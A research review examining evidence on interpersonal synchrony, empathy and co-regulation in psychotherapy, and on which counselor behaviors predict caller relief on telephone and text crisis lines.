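### Synchrony and liking

The evidence is strongest for liking. *A Narrative Review Examining the Utility of Interpersonal Synchrony* describes two experiments, with 44 and 74 participants, in which people tapped in time with an experimenter, tapped out of time, or did not tap. Participants who tapped more closely in time with the experimenter liked the experimenter more. In the larger experiment, this held after the researchers controlled for how much participants had liked the experimenter beforehand.

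Synchrony may also have a downside. For *Interpersonal synchrony feels good but impedes self-regulation of affect*, Galbusera, Finn and colleagues (2019) paired 66 adults who had never met and asked each pair to hold a five-minute "conversation without words" through improvised movement. The researchers tracked the motion of 11 segments of each person's body. Pairs who moved more in synchrony reported more positive feelings afterwards, and an increase of one standard deviation in synchrony predicted an increase of 0.31 in positive affect. But on a short questionnaire, people in more synchronous pairs also reported more difficulty regulating their own feelings.

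That trade-off is not well established, though it would matter a great deal for mirroring if pleasant attunement left people less able to calm themselves. Synchrony predicted scores only on the modulation part of the scale of difficulties in emotion regulation, not on the full scale. The statistical model also had to separate synchrony between two people from the coordination of each person's own limbs. These two measures were very highly correlated (.83), so the model's estimates can shift considerably from one small sample to the next.

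*Whole-body synchronization in autistic adults* (Schnitzler, Perla and Korn, 2026) used the same task with 32 pairs, of which 11 were autistic, 11 non-autistic and 10 mixed. Synchrony was not reliably related to positive feelings or self-regulation. The sample was small and 21 of the pairs included at least one autistic person, so the study does not directly refute the claim that synchrony impedes self-regulation. For now, though, that claim rests on one experiment with 33 pairs.

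### Synchrony, empathy and bond

In 2014, researchers reported that vocal synchrony might serve as an objective measure of a therapist's empathy. They analyzed 89 sessions of motivational interviewing, a counseling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. Trained actors played the clients. Therapist and client pitch correlated at .71 within real pairs and at about zero (−.08) when the researchers paired therapists and clients at random. The correlation was .80 in sessions that observers rated high in empathy and .36 in those rated low.

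A later study did not replicate the link between synchrony and empathy. *Modeling empathy as synchrony in clinician and patient vocally encoded emotional arousal* (2019) repeated the analysis on 208 brief counseling sessions about alcohol with young adults and 204 consultations in general practice. Synchrony was no higher in the more empathic sessions, whichever of two empathy scales the raters used, and whether the researchers measured pitch by the minute or over the whole session. Differences in language, culture or setting could explain the different result, but the newer samples deserve more weight because each was more than twice the size of the original. Xiao, Bone and Van Segbroeck (2014), in *Modeling therapist empathy through prosody in drug addiction counseling*, found that therapists with high-pitched, energetic speech tended to receive lower empathy ratings. Observers may associate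 empathy more with a calm voice than with one that matches the client's.

*Associations of patient-rated emotional bond and vocally encoded emotional arousal*, by Bryan, Baucom and colleagues (2018), is the study closest to crisis work. It used recordings of emergency appointments with 54 suicidal soldiers and the soldiers' own ratings of their bond with the clinician. Each appointment had a risk assessment interview and then a crisis intervention, in which clinician and soldier planned how to handle the crisis. During the intervention, soldiers who reported a stronger bond had voices that were more in step with the clinician's, and the clinician's influence reduced the swings in their arousal. During the interview, the bond was unrelated to how closely the voices were in step, and for soldiers who reported a stronger bond, the clinician's influence increased the swings in their arousal.

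A patient can therefore feel close to a clinician while becoming either steadier or more agitated, depending on the stage of the appointment. Soldiers who trusted the clinician may have shown more emotion when they talked about wanting to die, or a clinician who stirred up emotion may have seemed to care more. Bryan and colleagues measured the bond but not later suicidal thoughts, so their results don't show whether the steadying influence helped anyone recover. Routine questioning may also explain part of the contrast. Nasir, Baucom and colleagues (2017) found in *Complexity in speech and its relation to emotional bond* that patients and therapists adapted to each other's speech less during suicide risk interviews than in regular interactions.

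In *Vocal Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, Reich, Berman and colleagues (2014) found that ordinary psychotherapy sessions with more pitch synchrony had poorer relationships and more distressed clients. But *Synchrony in Psychotherapy* describes several experiments with simulated sessions in which therapists came across as more empathic when instructed to move more in step with the patient. Because the therapists changed their behavior on instruction, these experiments can show that synchronized movement caused them to seem more empathic, whereas recordings of real therapy cannot show cause and effect.

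### Synchrony and recovery

A few studies have tested whether one person's arousal brings down the other's. One applied models of changing emotion to 227 recorded sessions of motivational interviewing and found that therapist and client influenced each other unequally. When clients became more volatile, therapists became less so, which is rather unlike matching. Larger changes in a therapist's arousal slowed the client's tendency to become more aroused as the session went on, and larger changes in a client's arousal slowed the therapist's tendency to calm down. These results are closer to co-regulation in the strict sense than most earlier evidence from adults.

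Paz, Rafaeli and colleagues (2021), in *Intrapersonal and interpersonal vocal affect dynamics during psychotherapy*, connected this kind of influence to how clients felt. They use "dampening" to mean pulling a person's vocal arousal back towards its baseline. Clients and therapists dampened their own and each other's arousal, and sessions in which they dampened each other's more had better outcomes on a well-being questionnaire that clients completed before and after. This measure improves on the bond ratings, but it covers a single session, and the study cannot rule out that clients who were already improving were easier to settle.

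It also matters whether the therapist or the client leads. In imagery rescripting, a client revisits a distressing memory and imagines it turning out differently. *Clients' Emotional Experiences Tied to Therapist-Led (but Not Client-Led) Physiological Synchrony* tracked skin conductance, which rises with arousal, during this treatment. Clients reported less anxiety and depression and more contentment when their arousal followed the therapist's, but more anxiety when the therapist's arousal followed theirs. Neither pattern was related to anger.

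The results for vocal pitch are partly similar. *The Self and Its Intersubjective Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, a systematic review, reports that in the study by Reich and colleagues, therapists who adjusted to shifts in the patient's pitch had patients with more depressive symptoms. But when the therapist led the changes in pitch, patients rated the relationship lower. A therapist who leads emotionally may help a client settle, but the client may not like the therapist more as a result.

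Matching resembles the pattern in which the therapist follows the client, so these results are some reason to be wary of it. But the cause could run the other way, because therapists may find it harder not to follow a more anxious client. High synchrony can also be a sign that the person who should be calming the other is struggling. *The Social, Decoupled Self* mentions research in which anxious parents were more physiologically in step with their infants than calmer parents were, apparently because they reacted strongly to small changes in the infant's arousal.

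Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how they measure synchrony. *Cross-Correlation- and Entropy-Based Measures of Movement Synchrony* reports that different ways of calculating synchrony do not agree with one another and lead to different associations with depressive symptoms. A single score for a whole session may also average over very different exchanges. *State-dependent dynamics of therapist-client affect in psychotherapy* (2026) found that models that linked the two people's emotions fitted better than models that treated them as independent, but also that pairs moved between several patterns of linkage during a session. The contrast Bryan and colleagues found between interview and intervention could be an example.

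### Which predictions survive?

None of these studies varied the intensity of a reply while keeping its content the same, so we can't tell from them whether an intense reply can calm someone if it is clearly about that person's feeling. The findings on dampening and on who follows whom suggest that a steady responder is better, but a responder can still name a strong feeling in a steady voice, and Gergely and Watson would expect that to calm the person.

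The evidence is mixed on whether putting feelings into words is enough. In the 2004 experiment by Lepore and colleagues, people who talked about the film with nobody listening recovered no better than people who did not talk. But in the 2000 experiment, which Lepore also led, people who talked alone felt less stressed at the second viewing than people who had not talked.

The experiment supported Rimé's central prediction but barely tested Rogers's. The sympathetic listeners had a list of set questions. Nobody asked them to guess, as Rogers did, what the other person felt and revise the guess until that person recognized the feeling. The finding that general sympathy does not produce recovery is compatible with Rogers's view.

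Nils and Rimé's results fit poorly with their theory that people are least open to a new perspective soon after an upsetting event, because reframing worked within minutes of the film. They still suggest comfort first and reframing later for events in real life. That may be right, since the employee is much more attached to one interpretation of the group email than a viewer is to one interpretation of a documentary, but the experiment did not test it.

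### From voice to text

The voice findings are hard to apply to text because pitch reveals arousal that speakers may not intend to show, while people who type choose their words and can delete them. A therapist who is speaking can also match a client's anger in words but not in voice, by saying "that's infuriating" in a level tone. In text, the reader has to imagine the tone, so the same sentence might seem calmer or angrier than its writer intended.

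An assistant that replies in text has no pulse or vocal pitch for a user to synchronize with. Researchers could instead score the emotional intensity of successive messages and test whether the scores rise and fall together. But this would measure wording, which can't be assumed to relate to bond or recovery as pitch does. Even between pitch and movement, the results for bond differ in direction.

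The disclosure experiments should transfer better, since they mostly varied what the listener said. The validating lines from the Ohio State script would need little change as typed messages, as would the facts and arguments that Nils and Rimé's listeners used for reframing. But the sympathy in Nils and Rimé's experiment came from a close friend or relative in the same room. Sympathy from a stranger or an assistant on a screen might not make anyone feel less lonely, even for a day.

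## Which counselor behaviors go with better outcomes on telephone crisis lines?

People who call telephone crisis lines are in real distress, and the sympathy they receive comes from a stranger. Spahn and colleagues reviewed nine studies of these lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after calls. Comparison groups are rare in this research, so the counselor may have contributed little to the drop. It is more useful to compare calls in which counselors behaved differently.

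Most of this research concerns two counselor styles, active listening and collaborative problem solving. *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises* (Cox, Wojcik and colleagues, 2021) defines active listening as using empathy and reflection to help people find their own resources and make their own plans. In collaborative problem solving, the counselor gathers information about the person and the problem and suggests possible plans. Services disagree about how to balance the two. Samaritans, the UK helpline, offers nondirective listening and does not advise callers, while many suicide prevention lines expect counselors to assess risk and intervene.

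### Nondirective replies within a directive call

*Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles with Suicidal Callers* (Mishara and Daigle, 1997) reports the first large comparison, from two suicide prevention centers in Quebec. Ethics committees forbade recording calls, so observers listened live through a device that gave no signal on the line and sorted every response into one of 20 categories as they heard it. They coded 66,953 responses by 110 volunteers in 617 calls. When two observers coded the same call, they agreed on 86% of the responses.

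A response was anything the volunteer said between two remarks by the caller. Calls averaged 15 minutes, with a response about every eight seconds, so many of the responses were only a word or two. The most common category was acceptance, short remarks such as "I see" and "Go on," which made up 34% of responses in the average call. Questions to steer the call or investigate a problem made up 26%, and information, suggestions and advice made up 15%.

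Observers rated the caller's depressed mood on a five-point scale at the beginning and end of the call. Volunteers rated suicidal urgency, the likelihood of an attempt within two days, on a nine-point scale. Mood improved in 14% of calls and urgency fell in 27%, and most of the other calls showed no change. Volunteers also tried to get the caller to agree not to attempt suicide and to take further steps, such as contacting the center again, and they succeeded in 68% of calls.

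A statistical program then divided the calls into two groups by their mix of responses. The group Mishara and Daigle called "Rogerian" had more acceptance, more approval of the caller's actions, and more unfinished sentences that invited the caller to go on. The "directive" group had more questions, more advice, and more statements rejecting something the caller had said.

| Outcome | Rogerian style (391 calls) | Directive style (226 calls) |
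|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood improved | 16% | 10% |
| Suicidal urgency fell | 28% | 25% |
| Caller and volunteer reached an agreement | 72% | 61% |
| Caller hung up early | 11% | 20% |

The difference in mood was statistically significant but small, at 0.12 points on the five-point scale (about a quarter of a standard deviation), and the difference in urgency was not significant.

Even the most Rogerian calls were fairly directive, because both centers required volunteers to assess suicide risk and propose an agreement. Callers did somewhat better when more of the volunteer's other responses encouraged them to keep talking. No volunteer tried nondirective listening alone, and Mishara and Daigle warn against reading the results as support for it. Centers usually tell volunteers to be very directive when danger is high, for example by telling the caller, "Put down the gun."

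Some of the benefits also depended on whether the person called regularly. Mishara and Daigle divided the calls into thirds by the share of the counselor's responses that were Rogerian. A larger share was associated with better mood among all callers, but with lower urgency and more agreements only among people who did not call regularly. Regular callers may have long-standing problems that a single call can't do much about.

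The "Rogerian" label is misleading about mirroring. Mishara and Daigle put reflection in a separate category, which covered both reflecting feelings and restating what the caller had said, and it was more common in the directive calls. Their results therefore support letting people talk and approving of something they have done, but they don't support reflecting feelings.

The cause of these differences is also unclear. Volunteers may have become directive with callers who were harder to help, but the observers did not code what callers said, so this can't be checked. Directive calls had more of one kind of response that included lines such as "Speak louder, I can't hear you," which volunteers would say more often to a confused or withdrawn caller. Directive volunteers may have caused the hang-ups, or they may have asked more questions because the callers were already losing interest.

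Two features of the analysis probably make the results look more certain than they are. The 617 calls came from only 263 people, but the statistical tests treated each call as independent. The observers who coded a volunteer's style also rated the caller's mood. Mishara and Daigle had no control group because they thought it unethical to withhold or vary help when a caller might die.

The urgency ratings have a different weakness, because volunteers rated their own calls. They reported a rise in urgency in only two calls. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a later study of 1,206 Quebec calls in which urgency rose in 7.8%. The scales differed, but calls may go badly more often than the volunteers' ratings suggest.

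### Empathy predicted improvement, but active listening did not

In a 2007 study by Mishara and colleagues, silent monitors listened to 2,611 calls to 14 US helplines, and the researchers analyzed outcomes for the 1,431 crisis calls. The monitors' ratings of empathy and respect predicted better outcomes. So did two scales that the researchers built with factor analysis, which groups behaviors that tend to occur together: "supportive approach and good contact" and "collaborative problem solving." Active listening did not predict better outcomes. Hoffberg and colleagues add that the behaviors linked to better outcomes also went with fewer hang-ups.

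Cox and colleagues, who based their definitions partly on this study, count reflections of feeling, restatements, and approval and reassurance as active listening. They count closed questions, information and direct guidance as problem solving. Their definition of active listening also includes empathy, yet empathy rated by itself predicted improvement in the 2007 study. The part that did not help was therefore most likely the technique of reflecting and restating. A counselor can say "You sound hurt" after every remark and still seem uninterested. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about psychotherapy in their meta-analysis, *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*.

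Cox and colleagues cite the 1997 study as evidence for active listening and the 2007 study as evidence for problem solving. The studies conflict less than those citations suggest, because the 1997 result came largely from brief encouragement and the 2007 result from something closer to reflection. Both are compatible with a counselor who shows interest, lets the caller talk and then works on the problem with them. In the example of the lost promotion, the calm reply names the anger and hurt and then asks what would help most. The telephone studies support asking that question at least as strongly as naming the feelings.

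Empathy's advantage over active listening may come partly from the same monitor scoring both counselor and caller. The empathy score reflects an overall impression, so a good ending should raise it more than the score for reflections, which are easier to identify one at a time.

Warm responses may also seem more helpful than they are because they are being compared with cold or hostile ones that do harm, as in the experiments on validation. Hoffberg and colleagues report that helpers fell below minimum standards in 15.6% of calls, for example by lacking empathy or respect, and that in four calls the helper told the caller to go ahead with suicide.

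Collaborative problem solving requires a willing caller, so some of its link with improvement may come from callers who were ready to cooperate from the start. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who are at Imminent Risk* (2016) used counselors' reports on 491 calls from people in immediate danger. Counselors got callers to collaborate in keeping themselves safe in 76.4% of the calls, and they sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration in 24.6%. More engaged callers were more likely to collaborate.

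To avoid differences between callers, one study gave 40 experienced telephone counselors the same role-played call. The person playing the caller rated seven counselors extremely helpful and nine notably less helpful. The more helpful counselors talked more, took the initiative in structuring the call, and addressed practical as well as emotional concerns. This supports the 2007 finding on problem solving, although the caller had no real crisis to recover from.

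### A randomized trial of counselor training

Stronger evidence about cause comes from a trial of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a course that teaches counselors how to talk with someone who is thinking of suicide. In *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training*, Gould, Cross and colleagues studied the course as it was introduced across the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, now 988. The trial randomized when each center received the training, so centers still waiting served as a comparison. Silent monitors listened to 1,507 calls at 17 centers from 1,410 suicidal people in 2008 and 2009.

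By the end of the call, the odds that a caller seemed less suicidal were 1.74 times as high with a trained counselor as with an untrained one. The odds were 1.46 times as high for seeming less overwhelmed, 1.35 times for seeming more hopeful and 1.31 times for seeming less depressed. The randomized design makes it less likely that trained counselors had easier callers.

Hoffberg and colleagues report that trained counselors were more likely than untrained ones to explore callers' reasons for living (odds ratio 1.46) and their ambivalence about dying (1.65). They were no more likely to ask about plans, intent or past attempts. The training did not work by making counselors noticeably warmer. LivingWorks (2023), which provides the course, quotes the trial's finding that trained counselors showed no more positive behaviors than untrained ones, and no fewer negative ones.

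A counselor who explores ambivalence draws out a feeling the caller may have barely expressed, such as a wish to see a child grow up, which mirroring only the despair would miss. However, the trial randomized the whole course, so it can't show that exploring ambivalence produced the improvement.

### When in the call each behavior occurs

These comparisons all treat a call as a single unit, though counselors do different things at different points. Researchers who divided calls into stages sorted counselors' statements into four categories: creating a good climate, assessing the crisis, responding to feelings and working on solutions. Climate-building was less common in the middle of the call than at the start and tended to increase again at the end. Assessment declined over the call. Attention to feelings tended to peak in the middle, and work on solutions rose throughout.

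Calls that changed in this way seem to have gone better. Echterling and Hartsough found in *Relationship of Telephone Crisis Intervention Process to Successful Crisis Resolution* that systematic shifts in three of the four categories predicted a successful outcome. Openshaw's Purdue dissertation, *Telephone Crisis Intervention*, found that more assessment early in the call and more attention to feelings in the middle were related to one aspect of a successful outcome. Cox and colleagues note that Echterling and Hartsough studied a small sample of mostly nonsuicidal callers, but their own study of online chats found a similar shift from listening to problem solving.

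Timing may also explain the 2007 result on active listening. If reflecting a feeling helps in the middle of a call but hinders the caller near the end, a score for the whole call could show no effect. A counselor who reflects for five minutes and then turns to solutions may also get a similar score to one who spreads reflections throughout the call.

The evidence for a best sequence is partly circular, though. Echterling and Hartsough judged success with a form that listed nine caller behaviors, including expressing feelings, stating a plan of action and accepting a referral. A caller is unlikely to state a plan before the conversation reaches solutions, and one who hangs up after three minutes probably won't get that far. The sequence may therefore only show that a call wasn't cut short.

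### What callers reported afterwards

Kalafat, Gould and colleagues (2007), in *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1*, questioned 1,617 callers whom counselors had classed as nonsuicidal, and reached 801 of them again within about three weeks. Callers reported less distress and hopelessness by the end of the call and less still at follow-up, though some of the later improvement would probably have happened anyway. Nearly 12% of those reached again said they had had suicidal thoughts during the call or since. Counselors can't detect such thoughts by listening sympathetically if the caller doesn't mention them, and in half of the calls in the 2007 monitoring study, counselors didn't ask about them.

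The companion study, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), covered 1,085 suicidal callers, of whom 380 took part in the follow-up. Their hopelessness and psychological pain continued to fall after the call, but their intent to die did not, and 43.2% had suicidal thoughts again. Intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest predictor of later suicidality. Measures taken at the end of a call can therefore help predict how callers fare in the following weeks, at least when they cover suicidal intent and not just satisfaction.

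Neither follow-up study shows which counselor behaviors led to better results. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, came closer by interviewing 437 suicidal callers to 12 centers, on average 13 days after the call. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves, but 40.8% had suicidal thoughts after the call.

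The callers rated their counselors on three scales. Engagement covered feeling welcome, heard and less alone, and getting help to explore feelings. Collaborative problem solving covered working on the situation as partners and feeling empowered. Safety covered talking about suicide, accurate understanding of the risk, ways to stay safe and reasons for living. Callers who gave higher ratings on any of the three were less likely to report that suicidal thoughts had returned and more likely to say the call had helped a lot.

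The results from Gould and colleagues don't show that any one counselor behavior matters more than the others. Each extra point for engagement went with 24% lower odds of renewed suicidal thoughts, against 13% for each of the other scales, but a point covers more of the engagement scale. Because so few callers gave low scores, Gould and colleagues had compressed engagement into four levels and the others into eight. From the lowest level to the highest, the same figures imply odds ratios of about 0.44 for engagement and 0.38 for each of the others. The scales also overlapped, with correlations between .56 and .71, which makes it hard to separate their effects. None of the questions distinguished counselors who shared the caller's intensity from those who acknowledged the feeling calmly.

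Gould and colleagues thought it notable that callers' ratings of their counselors were related to later suicidal thoughts as well as to satisfaction. But callers gave these ratings up to 97 days after the call, when they already knew how the following days had gone. Someone whose suicidal thoughts had returned may have remembered the counselor less favorably. Callers who had a stronger wish to die at the time of the call were also more likely to have suicidal thoughts again, and the analysis did not adjust for this. Gould and colleagues reasoned that counselors were trying to change that wish, so adjusting for it could hide part of the counselors' effect.

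Recruitment also favored good calls. Counselors asked for permission at the end of the conversation, which excluded anyone who had already hung up, and they did not ask people who needed emergency services. Only three of the callers interviewed said the call had made things worse, too few for Gould and colleagues to analyze what had gone wrong.

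## Which counselor behaviors predict relief on text and chat lines?

So far, few studies have linked counselors' written replies to outcomes. Spahn and colleagues found only seven studies of crisis help by chat, email or forum, all from Canada, the United States or the Netherlands. Computer analyses of transcripts add to these, but several of the largest use data from one service, Crisis Text Line.

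### How distress changes during a chat

People use fewer distress words as a chat goes on, so anything counselors tend to do near the end will appear to calm them. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* (Mazzer, 2025) measured this decline in 6,618 chats from April to June 2023. Counselors, researchers and people who had been in crisis themselves helped draw up a list of 137 distress terms, such as "hard," "bad" and "alone." Help-seekers used an average of 3.64 of these terms in the first third of a chat, 2.73 in the middle third and 1.70 in the last, a fall of 0.79 standard deviations from first to last. Their use of words about suicide fell by 0.49 standard deviations, mostly in the last third.

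Words for positive emotion became slightly less common (by 0.15 standard deviations), and optimistic words stayed about as common. Mazzer suggests that people may begin with some hope or relief because they have decided to get help, and that most want to escape an intensely negative state rather than reach a happy one.

Althoff and colleagues found that texters' language did become more positive, but they measured positive words as a share of all emotional words. That share rises when negative words become rarer, even if positive words do not become more common, so the two results are compatible.

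Counting distress words is a crude way to measure relief. "I'm not scared any more" and "I'm scared" get the same count, and the count also changes with the subject. Someone deciding whom to call tomorrow will use fewer distress words than someone describing a breakup, whether or not they feel better.

People also varied widely around the average. *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling* sorted 6,207 sessions into three patterns. In 63.1% of them, the help-seeker's language became more negative and then recovered. It improved steadily in 18.9% and deteriorated in 18.0%. The odds of leaving early were nearly ten times as high for people whose language deteriorated as for those whose language worsened and then recovered.

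Because a dip is so common, a reply can be followed by more distress and still be useful. *Empath* compared texters' distress just before and after each volunteer message in 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief, all with texters who identified as Black or African American. Distress fell most after the volunteer gave information. It also fell after suggestions and affirmation or reassurance, fell less after reflections of feeling, and rose slightly after questions and restatements. The researchers point out that questions and restatements invite people to say more about something painful.

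The strong result for information may simply reflect texters' politeness. In one of the paper's examples, a volunteer describes an online community for grieving people and the texter answers, "Thank you so much!" The researchers had a language model label the emotion in each message and converted the labels into distress scores, so polite thanks for a link could count as a fall in distress.

### Comparing more and less successful counselors

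Althoff and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing counselors instead of single messages. They had 80,885 conversations by 408 counselors, and texters had said whether they felt better, the same or worse in 15,555 of them. Only "better" counted as a success. From the 113 counselors with more than 15 rated conversations of at least 30 messages, they compared the 40 most successful with the 40 least successful. Success rates ranged from 66.3% to 85.5% in the first group and from 42.1% to 58.6% in the second.

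The reasoning is that even an excellent counselor will fail with some people, but hard and easy cases should balance out over time. With only 16 conversations, though, a counselor with a long-run success rate of 60% has roughly a one in three chance of scoring below 50% or above 70%. Luck therefore probably put some counselors in the wrong group, which would tend to hide real differences in behavior more than create false ones.

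Counselors seem to differ consistently in how well their conversations end. In *Adapting from Downturns*, a language model rated each ending, and counselors' average ratings across 25 of their conversations correlated at .45 with their averages across 25 others.

Althoff and colleagues also grouped texters' first descriptions of their problem by wording, so that they could compare replies to the same situation. This gave 589 clusters of nearly identical openings. They searched the counselors' replies for phrases typical of particular behaviors.

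| Feature of the reply | More successful counselors | Less successful counselors |
|---|---|---|
| Check question | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Question about suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanks or appreciation | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Hedge, such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Surprise | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Average length (tokens, roughly words) | 15.8 | 11.8 |

Every difference except the one for surprise was statistically significant. A check question here is a phrase such as "that sounds like..." that shows understanding without adding an opinion or advice, even if it isn't phrased as a question. This makes it the closest thing in the study to calm acknowledgement. When combined with a hedge, it resembles Rogers's practice of offering a guess and waiting to be corrected. For example, a counselor might write to the employee who lost the promotion, "It sounds like maybe the group email hurt as much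 as the decision."

The surprise category included phrases such as "oh, this sounds really awful," which were the closest the study came to an intense reply. These phrases appeared in only about 3% of replies from either group, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether they help. Check questions were also uncommon, even among the more successful counselors, and can explain only part of the gap in success.

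The more successful counselors used fewer stock replies. Althoff and colleagues found fewer near-copies of these counselors' replies elsewhere in the data. These counselors also adapted more. The researchers divided each conversation into fifths and compared the words counselors used in conversations that ended well with those they used in conversations that ended badly. Their word choices were similar at first and then diverged, more so for the more successful counselors, who may have noticed when a conversation was going badly and tried something else. Texters who are recovering also give counselors different things to talk about, but that would be true for more and less successful counselors alike.

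Texters who felt better afterwards had also shifted further from talking about the past to talking about the future, written less about themselves and more about other people, and used a larger share of positive words. Counselors may have encouraged this, since texters were about 4 to 5% more likely to use one of these kinds of words when the counselor had just done so. The effect is small, and part of it may come from texters answering questions. A texter asked "What will you do tomorrow?" has to mention the future to answer, even if their outlook has not changed.

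Counselor behavior, at least as the researchers measured it, only weakly predicts how an individual texter will feel. They built a model to predict success from the first 80% of a conversation and tested how often it ranked a random successful conversation above a random unsuccessful one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. The model did it about 61% of the time using the measures of counselor behavior, 65% when it also used the counselor's individual words and word pairs, and 71% when it used the texter's words as well.

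### Looking back and moving forward

A check question deals with what the texter has just said, while a question about tomorrow moves the conversation on. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil devised a measure of this difference, which they call orientation. It rests on the idea that a phrase which almost always gets the same kind of answer is probably meant to steer the conversation, and a phrase which almost always follows the same kind of message is probably meant to respond to it. They calculated it from about 352,000 messages by each side:

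1. Take a phrase that counselors use and collect the texter messages that came just before it and just after it.
2. Convert each texter message into a list of 25 numbers, so that messages on similar subjects get similar lists even if they use different words.
3. Find the center of the messages that came after the phrase, and calculate their average distance from it. This is the forward range. Do the same with the messages that came before, to get the backward range.
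4. Subtract one from the other: *orientation = backward range − forward range*.

Counselors can ask whether someone has "confided to anyone" after almost any message, but the replies mostly name possible confidants. This wide backward range and narrow forward range give the phrase a positive orientation, meaning that it moves the conversation forward. "Sounds frustrating" mostly follows accounts of frustrating situations and can lead to any kind of reply, so it has a negative orientation, meaning that it addresses what the person has already said.

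A sentence's score is a weighted average of the scores of its phrases. Counselors often look back and push forward in the same message, so each message gets two scores. Its lowest sentence score measures how far it looks back, and its highest measures how far it pushes forward. Of the messages with more than one sentence, 52% had one sentence that looked back and another that pushed forward. To check the measure, the researchers labeled 400 sentences by hand. Reflections and affirmations tended to look back, and problem-solving questions tended to push forward.

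Across 234,433 conversations, counselors looked back more and pushed forward less in those that texters rated helpful. A difficult texter might cause both unusual replies and a bad rating, so the researchers also measured 1,495 counselors' styles in half of their conversations and their ratings in the other half. The third of counselors who looked back most had ratings 0.30 standard deviations better, while the third who pushed forward least had ratings only 0.13 standard deviations better.

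However, counselors pushed forward less in the longest conversations, and counselors who pushed less tended to have longer conversations (by 0.54 standard deviations). Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that these conversations had stalled. But length is an ambiguous sign of failure, because in Althoff and colleagues' comparison of nearly identical openings, the more successful counselors averaged 57 messages per conversation and the less successful ones 47.

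The measure is limited as evidence about mirroring. It counts both "You have a lot of things on your plate" and "Those are great ways to improve the relationship" as responses to what the texter has said, so texters may have liked either hearing their difficulties reflected or being praised. The analysis also excluded conversations in which counselors assessed suicide risk, and it measured whether the conversation had helped, not whether the texter felt calmer.

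Moving on to problem solving looked more useful when the outcome was whether texters felt better. Althoff and colleagues used their five-stage model to compare conversations of similar length (40 to 60 messages). The more successful counselors spent less time on the texter's first account of the problem and more on solving it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the orientation results, because a counselor can look back during problem solving, for example by praising an idea the texter has just had.

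Cox and colleagues followed the same shift turn by turn in 269 chats with suicidal adults at a crisis center in British Columbia. Coders classed each counselor statement as active listening or problem solving, and judged 202 chats resolved and 67 unresolved. In resolved chats, listening fell from about 88% of statements at the start to about 9% by the end. In unresolved chats, it started at about 84%, fell more slowly, leveled off at about 40% and then rose to 46%. Cox and colleagues suggest that counselors in the unresolved chats had moved to solutions too early, noticed the strain and gone back to listening, without success.

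That late return to listening is doubtful. It began at turn 60, but the unresolved chats averaged about 30 turns with a standard deviation of 14, so very few can have lasted that long. The return may also come from the quadratic curve the researchers fitted, since a curve of that kind must rise again after it falls and levels off. The slower shift towards problem solving is better supported, but its cause is uncertain, partly because the researchers counted a refused referral as a sign of an unresolved chat.

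Poor counseling can also matter more than the balance between the two styles. In *Exploring crisis counsellor helping styles in online crisis counselling*, Kotlarczyk (2018) studied 100 chats and found that both styles rose and fell during a conversation, and that people were less likely to improve when counselors behaved in ways considered unhelpful.

### Encouragement, warmth and stock replies

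People who chat with 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline, rate nine statements such as "I feel hopeless" and "I feel trapped" before and after the chat. In *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) used 6,903 of these chats to train and test models that predict whether a person's total score improved. The best model was right 68% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing.

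The researchers then took the chats that the model had classified correctly and confidently, and looked for the counselor messages that had most influenced its predictions. They used the weight the model gave each message, and also removed messages one at a time to see how the prediction changed. Two psychologists from the helpline described what the counselor was doing in each influential message.

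In chats that improved, counselors often praised or encouraged the person, as in "You're amazing for taking this on right away." They also showed involvement by thinking along with the person and offering practical steps suited to their situation. In chats that did not improve, the influential messages were often ones in which the counselor ended the conversation early, sent the person elsewhere, apologized for slow replies, or used prewritten text such as a standard list of coping strategies. One counselor wrote, "That confusion must be troubling and occupying your thoughts," and then suggested another helpline. Acknowledging a feeling may do little good if the counselor immediately refers the person elsewhere.

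Côté and Mishara (2022), in *Effect of helping suicidal people using text messaging*, reached a similar result with different methods. In 112 transcripts from Canada's suicide prevention text line, reinforcing a strength or a positive action was the only technique that predicted a positive effect. Counselors almost always explored resources and discussed solutions, so those behaviors could hardly predict which conversations went well. With so few transcripts, the study could also have missed smaller effects.

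Encouragement could be a result of improvement as well as a cause. A counselor can praise someone for deciding to tell their therapist only after the person has decided to do it. Salmi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that in some influential messages counselors were giving thanks for a compliment, which probably came from someone who already felt better. In a randomized comparison, researchers would have to tell some counselors to look for a strength in every conversation, including the ones that were going badly.

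Generic praise may not help. One young adult LaForge and colleagues interviewed had been told she was brave for reaching out, but had wanted "some validation around the specifics of what I shared." Other interviewees complained of copied or formulaic replies.

*Adapting from Downturns* uses a model to forecast, after each message, how likely the texter is to leave abruptly, and identifies the reply after which that risk rose most. In one such reply, a counselor told a suicidal texter that they were brave for being so open, then asked for their first name. In a similar conversation much later, the same counselor offered support and asked what had happened recently to make the texter feel this way.

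In one example from a study of 1,488 counselors, a counselor whose conversations came to end better over time had begun to express care more directly and ask more about the texter's situation. In another, a counselor whose results did not improve moved from reassurance towards more distant questioning. The researchers' best method for predicting from early conversations who would improve was right 61.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the changes they identified are far from a reliable guide to improving.

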